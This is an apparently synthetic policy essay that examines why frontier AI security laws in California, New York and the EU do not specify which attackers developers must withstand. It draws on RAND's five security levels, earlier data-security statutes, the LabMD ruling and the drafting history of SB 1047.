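# Why frontier AI laws do not say which attackers developers must withstand

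## What the laws leave open, and the explanations to be tested

Frontier AI models are those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Since 2024, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have written rules for the companies that develop them. Each set of rules covers what a developer must do, or must tell the public it does, to stop outsiders and disloyal staff from copying a model. The EU's AI Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish an account of their security but sets no standard for it. Neither law specifies how capable an attacker the protection must stop, and attackers range from hobbyists to foreign intelligence services.

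Two state legislatures have passed bills that named a class of attacker. California's SB 1047, passed in 2024, named advanced persistent threats (skilled, well-funded intruders who get into an organisation's systems and stay there), but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, and the governor then negotiated a rewrite. Since legislators have written such clauses, their absence from the laws in force is harder to explain as an oversight.

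### What a thief would take

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, defines them to include every parameter that a developer derives by training on massive datasets.

Model weights are tempting to steal because models are expensive to train but cheap to run. RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Besides the weights, a thief needs computers and the model's architecture. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because an engineer can memorize it and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights.

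For a rival company or a government, then, theft saves most of the cost of catching up. Other thieves might care more about control than cost. A stolen model can run without the developer's monitoring and safeguards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that its new owners would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that keep developers careful.

Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Lawmakers have therefore had no documented theft to base a law on. RAND does count at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports on models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

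### The three blanks in a security duty

Any duty to keep something secure has to settle what the developer must protect, how reliably the protection must work, and against whom.

A law that covers "the model" may or may not cover the know-how behind it. Developers can gather weights on a few guarded machines, but the know-how is in code, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of it can escape in a short conversation.

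Words such as "reasonable" and "adequate" describe how reliable security must be, or how hard the developer must try. They can't set that standard alone, because how much effort is enough depends on the attacker. A good bicycle lock, for example, is reasonable protection against a passer-by but may not be against a professional thief.

The security profession has also moved away from specifying the attacker. RAND observes that general frameworks, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the US standards agency NIST, no longer set fixed levels and instead guide each organisation to define its own requirements. That works well enough when a company bears most of its own losses. When a breach would harm everyone else, two companies can follow the same framework and reach very different ideas of "robust", and the public bears the risk if a company sets its standard too low.

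### Five levels of security, five classes of attacker

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each as the protection needed to stop a matching class of hacking operations. It interviewed 32 experts, including six government national-security specialists and fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies, and sorted the operations into classes by skill, money, time and access.

| Level | Operation it should stop | People and time | Budget | Starting position |
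|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| SL2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have far fewer resources but real access |
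| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the power to intercept communications |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

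The classes describe operations, and the attackers named in them are only examples, so one government can appear in two rows. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year of the SL4 kind, and it reserves the SL5 class for the few operations they care about most. A statute that said only "state actors" would leave open whether developers must withstand a $10 million operation or a $1 billion one.

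The levels also offer different degrees of assurance. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024 RAND thought that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes, more hopefully, that builders can already use proven technology to construct very secure centres for running models, if the users accept limited connectivity and fixed software.

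RAND says outright that its framework is not meant as a legal standard, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who reprinted the five attacker classes in July 2026, call their version "descriptive rather than prescriptive". The framework describes what it would probably take to stop a given attacker, but someone else has to choose which attacker developers must withstand.

### One set of controls, two attackers

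A developer that carried out everything on RAND's list for SL3 would keep the weights on dedicated machines under central control. Staff would reach them only through a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult, and sensitive requests would need more than one person's approval. An elite outside team would regularly try to break in. Two independent layers of security would protect the weights, so that one could fail without compromising the other.

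Suppose a criminal group with ten skilled people, several months and a million dollars attacks a developer protected by two layers of security. The group finds a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, and uses it to get through one layer. It must then get through the other before its money runs out, while the developer's system monitors for unusual behaviour. Most such groups would fail at this point, which is what SL3 is meant to ensure.

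Then a state intelligence service tries the same building. It has 100 people and a year. It does not need to find a zero-day, because it keeps a stock of them. It can tap communications, and it can send someone to apply for a job and wait. The estimates in RAND's report for the chance that a single operation succeeds with each method look like this:

| Method | Criminal groups and insiders | Standard state operation | Top-priority state operation |
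|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using one zero-day | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribery | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Drawing on a large stock of zero-days | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Planting a job candidate | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Getting past physical access controls | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

These are rounded expert judgements of the odds against an ordinary technology company with basic security, not against an SL3 developer. Success means that a method brought the attacker closer to the weights, not necessarily that the attacker obtained them. The figures do show which methods each attacker can try, and RAND used them to set requirements. Its scale first requires a defence against a method at the lowest level whose attacker has more than a 20 per cent chance of success with it. In RAND's table,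 nine of the 38 methods stay at or below 20 per cent for criminals and insiders but rise above it for at least one class of state operation (the report's text counts eight). An SL3 developer following the rule need not defend against those nine. At SL4 the requirements include four independent layers of security, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and vetting of the company's investors.

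So the same developer's controls are reasonable against the gang and inadequate against the intelligence service. Moving up to SL4 would require much larger sacrifices of convenience and productivity. Even if a law named the attacker, experts could still disagree about which measures are enough. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures were enough against anybody, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

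The choice now has practical consequences, because a law that demanded SL4 would have put the whole industry in breach, while one that demanded "reasonable" security might have put no developer in breach. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both sit at or just below SL3, according to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Anthropic disputes how the newspaper characterised the assessments, and objects that RAND made them without access to its internal systems. But in its own risk report of August 2026, as Faisal describes it, Anthropic excludes state attackers with novel chains of zero-days from what its safeguards cover, and adds that no frontier developer meets that bar.

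### Five usual explanations

The most respectable explanation for leaving the attacker out is technology-neutral drafting, which means stating a duty's aim without specifying tools or methods, so that the text does not go out of date. If this was the motive, official papers should give durability or flexibility as the reason for the wording of the security clause in particular, and the rest of the law should avoid specifics too. A statute that sets its threshold at an exact quantity of computing power, and is unspecific only about the attacker, fits this explanation badly.

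The neutrality argument also has a conceptual problem, because an attacker is not a tool. A duty to withstand foreign intelligence services prescribes no particular software and would have made sense in 1990. A duty defined by an attacker's dollar budget would go out of date faster. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes a method of running largely autonomous attacks with AI, which the company first documented in November 2025 in a suspected state-sponsored campaign. Within a year, the method had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals. A million dollars therefore probably buys a criminal attacker more now than when RAND defined its tiers. Neutrality is a decent argument against writing RAND's figures into a statute, but a much weaker one against naming a tier in words.

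If lawmakers were instead reluctant to name foreign states, officials would mention diplomacy or trade, and successive drafts would drop references to states but keep those to criminals. If the drafts dropped criminals too, diplomacy explains little. A law can also describe a tier of attacker without accusing any country, as RAND's definitions do. The US government has no general taboo against naming foreign actors, either. In an unclassified joint advisory of September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese firms of extracting the abilities of American models through millions of queries, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The advisory is only modest evidence about how free a legislator felt in 2024, because it concerns companies and came from the executive branch after the main laws had passed.

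A more serious candidate explanation is secrecy, meaning that the people who know what foreign intelligence services can do are not allowed to put it in a public text. Many national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If secrecy were the reason, the records should contain closed briefings, a classified annex, a power for a cleared agency to set the standard later, or at least an official explaining that the details cannot be published. Yet RAND, drawing partly on those same experts, published attacker classes with headcounts and budgets. Classification might stop a legislature from checking whether those figures are right, but it wouldn't stop the legislature from naming intelligence services in a law.

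Industry lobbying is another possible explanation. Developers had the most obvious motive, given where they reportedly stand on the scale, but motive alone is weak evidence, and they objected to many things in these bills. Supporting this explanation would require a letter or testimony about the security clause, followed by an amendment that made the requested change. It would count against the explanation if the change came before the complaint, or if developers objected to liability, audits and fines in their letters but never mentioned the attacker.

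A developer would also have trouble arguing that it is impossible to list the attackers it must withstand. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment of companies' safety policies, quotes Anthropic's list of the attackers it plans for under one of its security standards: hacktivists, organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. A company that publishes such a list can still object to a legislature choosing the list for it.

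The last of the five usual explanations is that few legislators or their staff know enough about security to grade attackers. If so, hearings should lack security witnesses, staff papers should pass over the question, and terms should be used wrongly. This is hard to test because ignorance leaves little written evidence. But a legislature that didn't know how to name an attacker wouldn't have named one, and California's and New York's both did. For those two, the explanation can hold only in a weaker form, that members knew the phrase but could not judge what it would cost.

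### Three rivals

The usual explanations assume that someone considered specifying the attacker and decided against it or, in the case of ignorance, should have considered it. Three more mundane explanations don't need this assumption.

Perhaps the drafters copied the wording from older data-security laws, which already used "reasonable" and "appropriate". Legislators commonly borrow phrases that courts know. If that happened here, there should be matching phrases, cross-references, or a staff paper that cites the older statute. The clause should also have been vague from the first draft, whereas if lobbyists or diplomats removed the specifics, an earlier draft should contain them.

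Another possible explanation is that the law only requires disclosure. If developers only have to publish what they do, the law sets no security standard and so has no need to specify which attackers developers must withstand. Two kinds of evidence would support this explanation: statutes that use "describe" and "publish" where a security standard would use "implement" and "maintain", and official papers that present the law as a transparency measure. But a legislature can also require a company to disclose which attackers it plans for, much as the EU's Code of Practice does. A preference for disclosure therefore explains why a law sets no standard better than it explains why the law doesn't require developers to name the attackers they plan for.

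The remaining possibility is that drafters had no public scale of attackers to cite when they wrote. This depends on when such a scale was published. RAND published an interim report in 2023, and VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* covered it, emphasising its roughly 40 methods of attack. The five security levels were public by May 2024, when *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) summarised them from a paper it described as about to appear. The final report was out by 30 May 2024, when RAND's newsletter *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024) announced it.

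If the lack of a scale for grading attackers was the obstacle, laws written before RAND's scale should be silent, and later laws should cite it or at least show that someone considered it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act date from 2025, when the scale already existed, so this explanation fails for them. It is most plausible for the EU AI Act, whose negotiators reached their deal in December 2023. But even then, only a scale made for AI was missing, and a determined drafter could have used a general vocabulary for describing cyber threats. RAND itself cites one, STIX, which the standards body OASIS published in 2017. Vocabularies of this kind grade an attacker's sophistication in seven steps, from "none" to "strategic". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sets those steps beside RAND's classes.

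### How far drafting records can prove a motive

A drafting record consists of the successive versions of a text and the official papers that explain the changes. Researchers can use it to establish what changed and when, and often who asked for the change, but not why a majority voted for the result. Legislators have different reasons for the same vote, and they settle some of the hardest points in unrecorded conversations. Lobbyists may therefore have influenced a text even if there are no letters from them on file.

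A reason given for this clause in a staff paper or veto message is direct evidence, but it is also a reason someone was willing to give in public, and wanting the law to last sounds better than doing what the companies asked. A stated reason is stronger evidence when it embarrasses the person giving it, or when the bill's opponents give the same explanation.

An amendment is better evidence when the record shows the attacker in one version, a request to remove it, and a later version without it, ideally in the wording of the request. Even a complete record is better evidence of what caused the deletion than of the motive, because several groups may have asked for it for different reasons. If someone proposed an attacker clause and the others rejected it, the drafters must have known about the option, which weakens the explanations based on ignorance and on the missing scale. The rejection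 alone doesn't show whether secrecy, lobbying or one of the other explanations is right.

A document's silence is the weakest kind of evidence, and its weight depends on whether the writers had reason to mention the subject. For example, a California committee analysis, which legislative staff write on a bill before a hearing, might go through the opponents' objections one by one and list none to the security clause. That would be some evidence that nobody was fighting over the clause. A press release that mentioned no such objections would be no evidence of this, because its writers had no reason to list them.

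The word "reasonable" barely helps to distinguish between the explanations, because it is about as likely to appear if a lobbyist stripped the clause of specifics as if a drafter copied it from an older statute. The order of events is better evidence. If no draft ever named a particular type of attacker, that suggests copying, a disclosure design or inattention, whereas removing one that an earlier draft named suggests that somebody objected. A law can also have different causes at different stages. For instance, its drafters may have borrowed a vague phrase out of habit, and the industry may later have fought to keep it.

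## Earlier data-security laws and the words "reasonable" and "appropriate"

Anyone drafting a security duty for an American law in 2024 could borrow the wording of personal-data laws, which had required "administrative, technical, and physical" safeguards for fifty years. Administrative safeguards include staff training and rules about who may see which records. Technical ones include passwords and encryption, and physical ones include locks.

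The phrase began in laws that bind governments. The federal Privacy Act of 1974 applied it to federal agencies' records, and California closely copied that law for its own agencies. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 83* (2015), a staff analysis of a California data-security bill, summarises the state's version as requiring agencies to have "appropriate and reasonable" safeguards of all three types and to protect records against "anticipated threats or hazards".

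Congress later extended the formula to private companies. HIPAA, the health privacy statute of 1996, covers health insurers, many doctors and hospitals, and firms that process claims. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 covers financial institutions. Its security clause, in the U.S. Code's *Protection of nonpublic personal information* (1999), contains the same words as HIPAA's, "threats or hazards to the security or integrity". California and New York then imposed security duties on businesses in general. California's *AB 1950* (2004) added section 1798.81.5 to the state's Civil Code, and New York passed the SHIELD Act in 2019, which Justia's *2021 New York Laws* (2021) reprints.

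| Law | Wording of the duty | What the security is against |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA (1996) | "reasonable and appropriate administrative, technical, and physical safeguards" | "reasonably anticipated" threats or hazards, and unauthorised uses |
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (1999) | Regulators must set "appropriate standards" for "administrative, technical, and physical safeguards" | "any anticipated threats or hazards", and unauthorised access |
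| California Civil Code 1798.81.5 (2004) | "reasonable security procedures and practices appropriate to the nature of the information" | Unauthorised access, destruction, use, modification or disclosure |
| New York SHIELD Act (2019) | "reasonable safeguards to protect the security, confidentiality and integrity" of private information | "reasonably foreseeable" risks, in a list of measures that count as compliance |
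| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" | Risks including "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors" |

SB 1047's drafters reused the formula of earlier data-security laws almost word for word, but they named a class of attacker where HIPAA has "reasonably anticipated" threats. Their likelier models are HIPAA and California's law on state agencies, because the state's statute for businesses lacks the three-part phrase "administrative, technical, and physical." Since the formula can include a class of attacker, borrowing it can't by itself explain why other laws leave the attacker out.

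New York's legislature relied more openly on other laws. Under the SHIELD Act, a business that complies with laws like HIPAA or Gramm-Leach-Bliley also meets the state's data-security requirement, according to the National Law Review.

### The health department's reasons, and the FTC's doubts

Congress left the details of HIPAA security to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and told it to consider costs and the needs of small and rural providers. HHS published a proposal in 1998 and received about 2,350 comments. It explained its choices in *Health Insurance Reform* (2003), alongside the final Security Rule.

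HHS wanted a rule that both a country doctor and a national insurer could follow. It concluded that such organisations differed so much in size, resources and risk that it was "impossible to dictate a specific solution" for all of them. For example, the rule includes an electronic check that nobody has altered or destroyed the data, but HHS suggested that a small practice might reasonably keep paper copies instead.

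The department also wanted the rule to be technology-neutral. Many commenters had warned that detailed requirements could become obsolete and might hold back better technology. HHS agreed that technology was "simply moving too fast", and gave the example of handheld devices with internet access. Commenters had also complained about the burden of the proposal's 69 mandatory features. The final rule kept 13 as compulsory and added a category of "addressable" measures. An organisation must either adopt each addressable measure or explain in writing why it hasn't.

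Some commenters objected that this approach left the standards to the organisations' discretion, at the expense of patients' privacy. HHS replied that most commenters supported it, though the commenters included hospitals and insurers. It also said that organisations could not make their own rules, "only their own technology choices". But HHS left more than technology choices open. The same document describes the risks to health information, and the means of protecting it, as matters for each organisation's business judgement. An organisation that assesses its own risks also decides which intruders to plan for.

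The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates many financial firms under Gramm-Leach-Bliley, issued a rule in 2002 that required safeguards appropriate to a firm's size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data. Its *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021) added specific elements, such as encryption, testing and a second proof of identity at login. Many industry groups called the new elements too prescriptive and repeated the earlier warning that such requirements would quickly become outdated, while consumer groups, academics and security experts generally supported them. The FTC adopted them anyway, reasoning that most of them identify a problem the firm must address but let the firm choose the method.

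That overlap makes it harder to separate technology-neutral drafting from lobbying. Durability is a real concern, but companies also cite it when they want fewer specific duties. A legislator who cites it might have reached it independently or heard it from a lobbyist.

### Where "reasonable" gets its content

The duty of reasonable security comes from negligence law, which makes people liable for harm they cause by taking less care than a reasonable person would. Courts decide what counts as reasonable care case by case, so much of what the duty requires is decided after something has gone wrong.

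For consumer data, the FTC did much to define "reasonable" security. The advocacy group CDT (2017) counted more than sixty FTC data-security enforcement actions over fifteen years. At first the FTC pursued companies that had broken promises about privacy. From 2005 it argued that unreasonable security was unlawful whatever the company had promised. Most companies settled, so lawyers learned what the FTC considered unreasonable by reading its complaints and settlements.

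Industry standards can also define what counts as reasonable security. In a 2016 report, California's attorney general said that a business lacked reasonable security unless it implemented every applicable control on a list from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit. The blogger Dissent (2016) quoted the report in *California Attorney General Releases Report Defining “Reasonable” Data Security*.

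California's legislative staff were more cautious about a 2019 bill that would have counted a security programme as reasonable if it broadly followed guidance from the standards agency NIST. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1035* (2019), staff suggested deleting that part. They wrote that each organisation applies NIST's framework in its own way, so putting it into the law could confuse businesses and perhaps courts. The analysis lists no registered supporters or opponents, so staff recommended leaving "reasonable" open with no industry opposition on file. This is decent evidence that the choice was deliberate. But staff were concerned with legal clarity, and the alternative they considered was a framework for managing risk, not a class of attacker.

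AB 83, the 2015 bill, would have judged reasonableness partly by "the foreseeability of threats". The Senate Judiciary Committee staff cited that year's breach at the federal Office of Personnel Management and warned that even state-of-the-art systems need constant reassessment against "persistent threats". But the bill's criteria did not distinguish skilled, persistent intruders from ordinary thieves, and they never became law.

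Frontier AI has no comparable body of cases. No theft of model weights has been publicly confirmed, so courts and regulators have had little opportunity to decide what reasonable protection of weights means. When a frontier AI law borrows the word "reasonable" from data-security statutes, the word does not bring with it the meaning that sixty enforcement actions gave it there.

### LabMD and the order nobody could enforce

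LabMD was a medical laboratory that tested samples for cancer. Around 2005, someone installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. A 1,718-page file with the personal details of 9,300 people ended up in the manager's shared folder. Tiversa, a data-security company, downloaded the file in 2008 and offered to sell LabMD its services. After LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

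In 2016 the FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme, with "administrative, technical, and physical safeguards" appropriate to its size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order in *LabMD v Fed Trade Commission* (2018). The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's security had been negligent and unlawful, but held that no court could enforce a command to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

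To show why, the Eleventh Circuit imagined a hearing. The FTC complains that LabMD has failed to adopt measure x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC disagrees. Nothing in the order helps the judge choose between them. If the judge requires x anyway, the FTC can return to ask for y, and then z, until the court is in effect running LabMD's business. Each violation could cost up to $41,484, and the court thought that penalties under such a vague order might deny a company due process.

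The ruling did not strike down any statute for using the word "reasonable". Law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Daniel Solove (2018) called the ruling "quite narrow" and expected the FTC to keep building up its requirements case by case. The judges suggested that a narrower order, requiring LabMD to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs, would have been easy to enforce.

Naming an attacker would have only partly fixed the order. The experts would at least have been arguing about the same question, whether a programme without x could stop a given intruder, and a test break-in might have helped to settle it. But the judges wanted the order to identify particular acts, which naming a class of attacker doesn't do. A requirement to withstand highly capable attackers would also have been irrelevant to LabMD's actual lapse, since anyone on the file-sharing network could have taken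 the file.

### Does neutrality require silence about attackers?

HHS had good reasons not to prescribe tools, which can become obsolete, but a duty to keep out organised criminals would still have made sense after handheld devices arrived. Scalability is a better reason not to specify the attacker, because defending against the attackers a national insurer should withstand could bankrupt a country doctor. This reason is much weaker for frontier AI laws, which cover a small number of developers with very valuable models.

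The old formula covers attackers indirectly, through the phrase "reasonably anticipated" threats. These include any attacker that an organisation has good cause to expect, and a frontier developer has good cause to expect foreign intelligence services, so a lawyer could argue that the formula already covers them. But the formula does not require an organisation to stop every attacker it anticipates. HHS wrote that Congress did not mean protection "no matter how expensive", and that organisations should balance risks against costs. A developer could foresee a state operation, decide that stopping it would cost too much, and still maintain that its security was reasonable.

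The best reply for open wording is that attackers' abilities change too, sometimes within a year, as Anthropic's findings on AI-run attacks show. Regulators move more slowly. The FTC began reviewing its 2002 rule in 2016 and finished in 2021. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) proposed an overhaul of the 2003 rule, and the department's timeline showed no final version as of May 2026. A tier that was demanding when a legislature adopted it could stay in force long after it had become too weak.

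A fixed tier could also discourage developers from doing more than it required. Commenters asked the FTC to list text-message codes as an acceptable second proof of identity. It declined because firms might treat the listing as a safe harbour and stop considering whether the codes were adequate for the data at stake. Similarly, if a law named only criminal gangs, a developer that could stop them could cite the law when asked why it had not defended against spies.

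Drafters can reduce both risks. The FTC required encryption "consistent with current cryptographic standards", which ties the duty to standards that specialists keep up to date. A legislature could likewise name a broad class of attacker as a minimum and let an agency revise the definition. Without an agency competent to do that, however, a flexible definition would again leave a court with two experts who disagree, as in LabMD's imaginary hearing.

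### Telling a choice from a habit

HHS and the FTC published the objections to their flexible wording along with their answers, which shows that they chose it deliberately. Legislatures usually leave less of a record, and they may have used the same words because they had considered the question and preferred neutrality, or because a drafter copied them from a template.

The most useful evidence that drafters chose general wording deliberately is a record of them rejecting a more specific proposal and giving reasons, as the Assembly staff did in 2019. Those reasons would have to concern attackers, not just products or checklists, to explain why the laws don't specify an attacker. If drafters instead copied a phrase out of habit, without discussing it, they might also have copied details that don't suit the new subject. For example, a law about stolen model weights might refer to "substantial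 harm or inconvenience to any customer", as Gramm-Leach-Bliley does.

Drafters can also copy an older law on purpose to make laws consistent, which is a separate motive from keeping a text up to date as technology changes. For example, the analysis of AB 83 cited an older law with approval when it said that the bill would bring the standard for businesses closer to the one for state agencies.

Changes to a borrowed phrase also show what drafters considered. SB 1047's drafters added a class of attacker to a fifty-year-old formula, so they had thought about what the formula left out.

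## California's SB 1047, which named advanced persistent threats

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent what it called critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Legislative staff estimated that this was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model that then existed. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it, be able to shut it down, and write a detailed safety and security protocol.

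The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the enrolled bill, the final text that both houses passed and sent to the governor. Section 22603 requires "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. The protections must be "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model", including risks "from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". The first quoted phrase uses the old safeguards formula from data-security law. The words about attackers were in the bill when Wiener introduced it and remained when both houses passed it in late August.

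### A definition borrowed from NIST

The bill defines an advanced persistent threat (APT) as an adversary with "sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources". It can combine several kinds of attack, including hacking, physical intrusion and deception. It typically aims to establish itself in an organisation's computer systems and spread through them, so that it can steal information, disrupt important work, or be in a position to do so later.

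This is very nearly the definition that NIST published in 2011 in Special Publication 800-39, a guide to managing security risk. The drafters changed some words ("footholds" became "presence") and left out the last sentence, in which NIST describes an adversary that pursues its objectives repeatedly over a long period, adapts to the defender's resistance, and is determined to keep going for as long as it takes. The omission may have been tidying, but it removed most of what makes the threat persistent. California's version still describes an intruder who stays once inside, but it leaves out the repeated attempts. Security that stops an attacker's first attempt may fail against a later one, after the attacker has learned from earlier failures.

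Neither definition mentions governments, so a criminal syndicate with enough skill and money would qualify, as would a foreign intelligence service. "Significant resources" has no figure attached. On RAND's scale, the definition arguably covers everyone from the criminal syndicates of SL3 to the top-priority state operations of SL5, whose budgets differ by a factor of a thousand. The phrase "other sophisticated actors" extends the clause to attackers who don't meet the definition.

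The bill's drafters were able to write precise terms. They defined a computing cluster partly by the speed of its internal network, in gigabits per second, and gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. But they described the attacker vaguely, which had the advantage of keeping the definition current, since the standard for "sophisticated" rises as attackers improve.

### What a developer would have had to do about spies

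Suppose a developer protects its weights against criminal gangs but decides to leave state intelligence services out of its plan. Under a typical data-security law, it could try to argue that an attack by such a service was not "reasonably anticipated". SB 1047 would have made that argument much harder, because the bill included these attackers among the risks that a developer's protections had to be appropriate for.

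A developer could still have conceded that the clause covered spies and argued, as under the older laws, that stopping them would cost too much. The clause required only protections "appropriate in light of" certain risks and set no test of success, such as withstanding a simulated attack by a team of a given size or keeping the chance of theft below a given figure.

"Including from" could also be read more strictly, as referring back to "unauthorized access". The protections would then need to be aimed at preventing access by APTs in particular, but they would still only need to be reasonable and appropriate.

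The enrolled bill also listed factors for courts to consider in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. One was whether its safety and security protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with comparably powerful models. If no frontier developer can stop a state operation, that comparison favours a developer with no defence against one. The factors were "relevant but not conclusive". They applied to "reasonable care", a phrase the security clause doesn't use, so a court would have had to decide whether they governed that clause.

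From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The auditor would have had to decide how much protection against APTs was enough long before any judge did, and a redacted version of the audit report would have been public. Over time, these reports might have helped define what the clause required, as FTC settlements did for "reasonable" security for consumer data.

At least one summary of the bill did not mention the attackers. Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, told clients only that the protections "must be reasonably designed to prevent unauthorized access, misuse, or unsafe modifications".

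### Two edits in seven months

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill, dated from 7 February to 3 September. The legislature edited the security clause twice in that time. It also changed how far state guidance would bind developers, which mattered because the guidance could have specified the tier of attacker that the clause left out.

| Version | Change to the security clause | Status of state guidance |
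|---|---|---|
| 7 February, as introduced | Original wording, which mentions theft of model weights | Developers must implement it |
| 5 June | None | Developers must implement it, but it covers less |
| 18 June, committee amendments | Mention of theft of weights removed | Developers must consider it |
| Enrolled | "Reasonable" added | Developers must consider it, and a different body issues it |

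As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) called for protections to prevent the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, or inadvertent release or escape" of the weights, without using the word "reasonable" in that clause. The versions of 8 April and 5 June have the same wording.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the first edit, striking out the words about theft and release of the weights. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for the committee's 18 June hearing, gives no reason for this cut, though it describes the amendments in general as clarifying the bill. The cut changed little, since stealing weights requires unauthorised access, and theft of weights stayed on the list of incidents that developers had to report.

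In the same edit, the committee kept the reference to advanced persistent threats (APTs). Staff rewrote the sentence phrase by phrase, so they had an obvious opportunity to delete the reference if anybody had been pressing them to. Keeping it is better evidence that nobody was pressing for deletion than silence would be.

The second edit, which added "reasonable", came between early July and late August. The word is missing from the June amendments and from the draft quoted in *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. That draft is probably the version of 3 July, because it calculates penalties from the cost of computing power, whereas the June analysis describes penalties based on the cost of developing the model.

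*Guide to SB 1047*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes the clause with the word "reasonable" in it, using the text that followed the Assembly Appropriations Committee's amendments in mid-August. The legislature published two amended versions that month, on 19 and 22 August. According to LexBlog, the later amendments appeared to change only the composition of an oversight board, so "reasonable" almost certainly entered the clause on 19 August.

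### Nobody's request for "reasonable"

Anthropic has the best-documented influence of any company on the August amendments. In a letter to the chair of the Appropriations Committee on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) promised to support the bill if the legislature adopted all of the company's proposed changes. It objected to the bill's requirement that developers give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause a catastrophe. It proposed that companies write their own protocols and that, if a catastrophe happened, the quality of a company's protocol help determine whether it had taken "reasonable care".

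The legislature adopted much of this approach, and thezvi credits Anthropic with many of the changes. But Anthropic did not ask for any change to the security clause, including the addition of the word "reasonable".

A general revision of the bill better explains the word "reasonable". In August the legislature rewrote the whole bill in the language of negligence. A duty in the June version to "implement other reasonable measures" against critical harms became a duty to "take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures". The duty to install safeguards before releasing a model changed in the same way. A drafter making the duties consistent could easily have added "reasonable" to the security clause without thinking about attackers.

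The word "reasonable" probably had only a modest effect on the clause, because "appropriate in light of the risks" already let a developer argue about proportion. "Reasonable" gave the developer's lawyers a more familiar argument about cost. Someone may have asked for the word in another letter or in private. Such a request would show that they wanted a softer duty, but not that they wanted the reference to attackers removed, since it stayed in the clause.

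### What opponents complained about

A company that feared a duty to withstand foreign spies had the chance to say so. Anthropic's July letter does not mention APTs, though it discusses other parts of the bill in detail, including the deadline for reporting incidents (15 days instead of 72 hours), the whistleblower rights of subcontractors (which Anthropic feared might extend to food vendors), and how much must be spent modifying a model before it counts as a new one.

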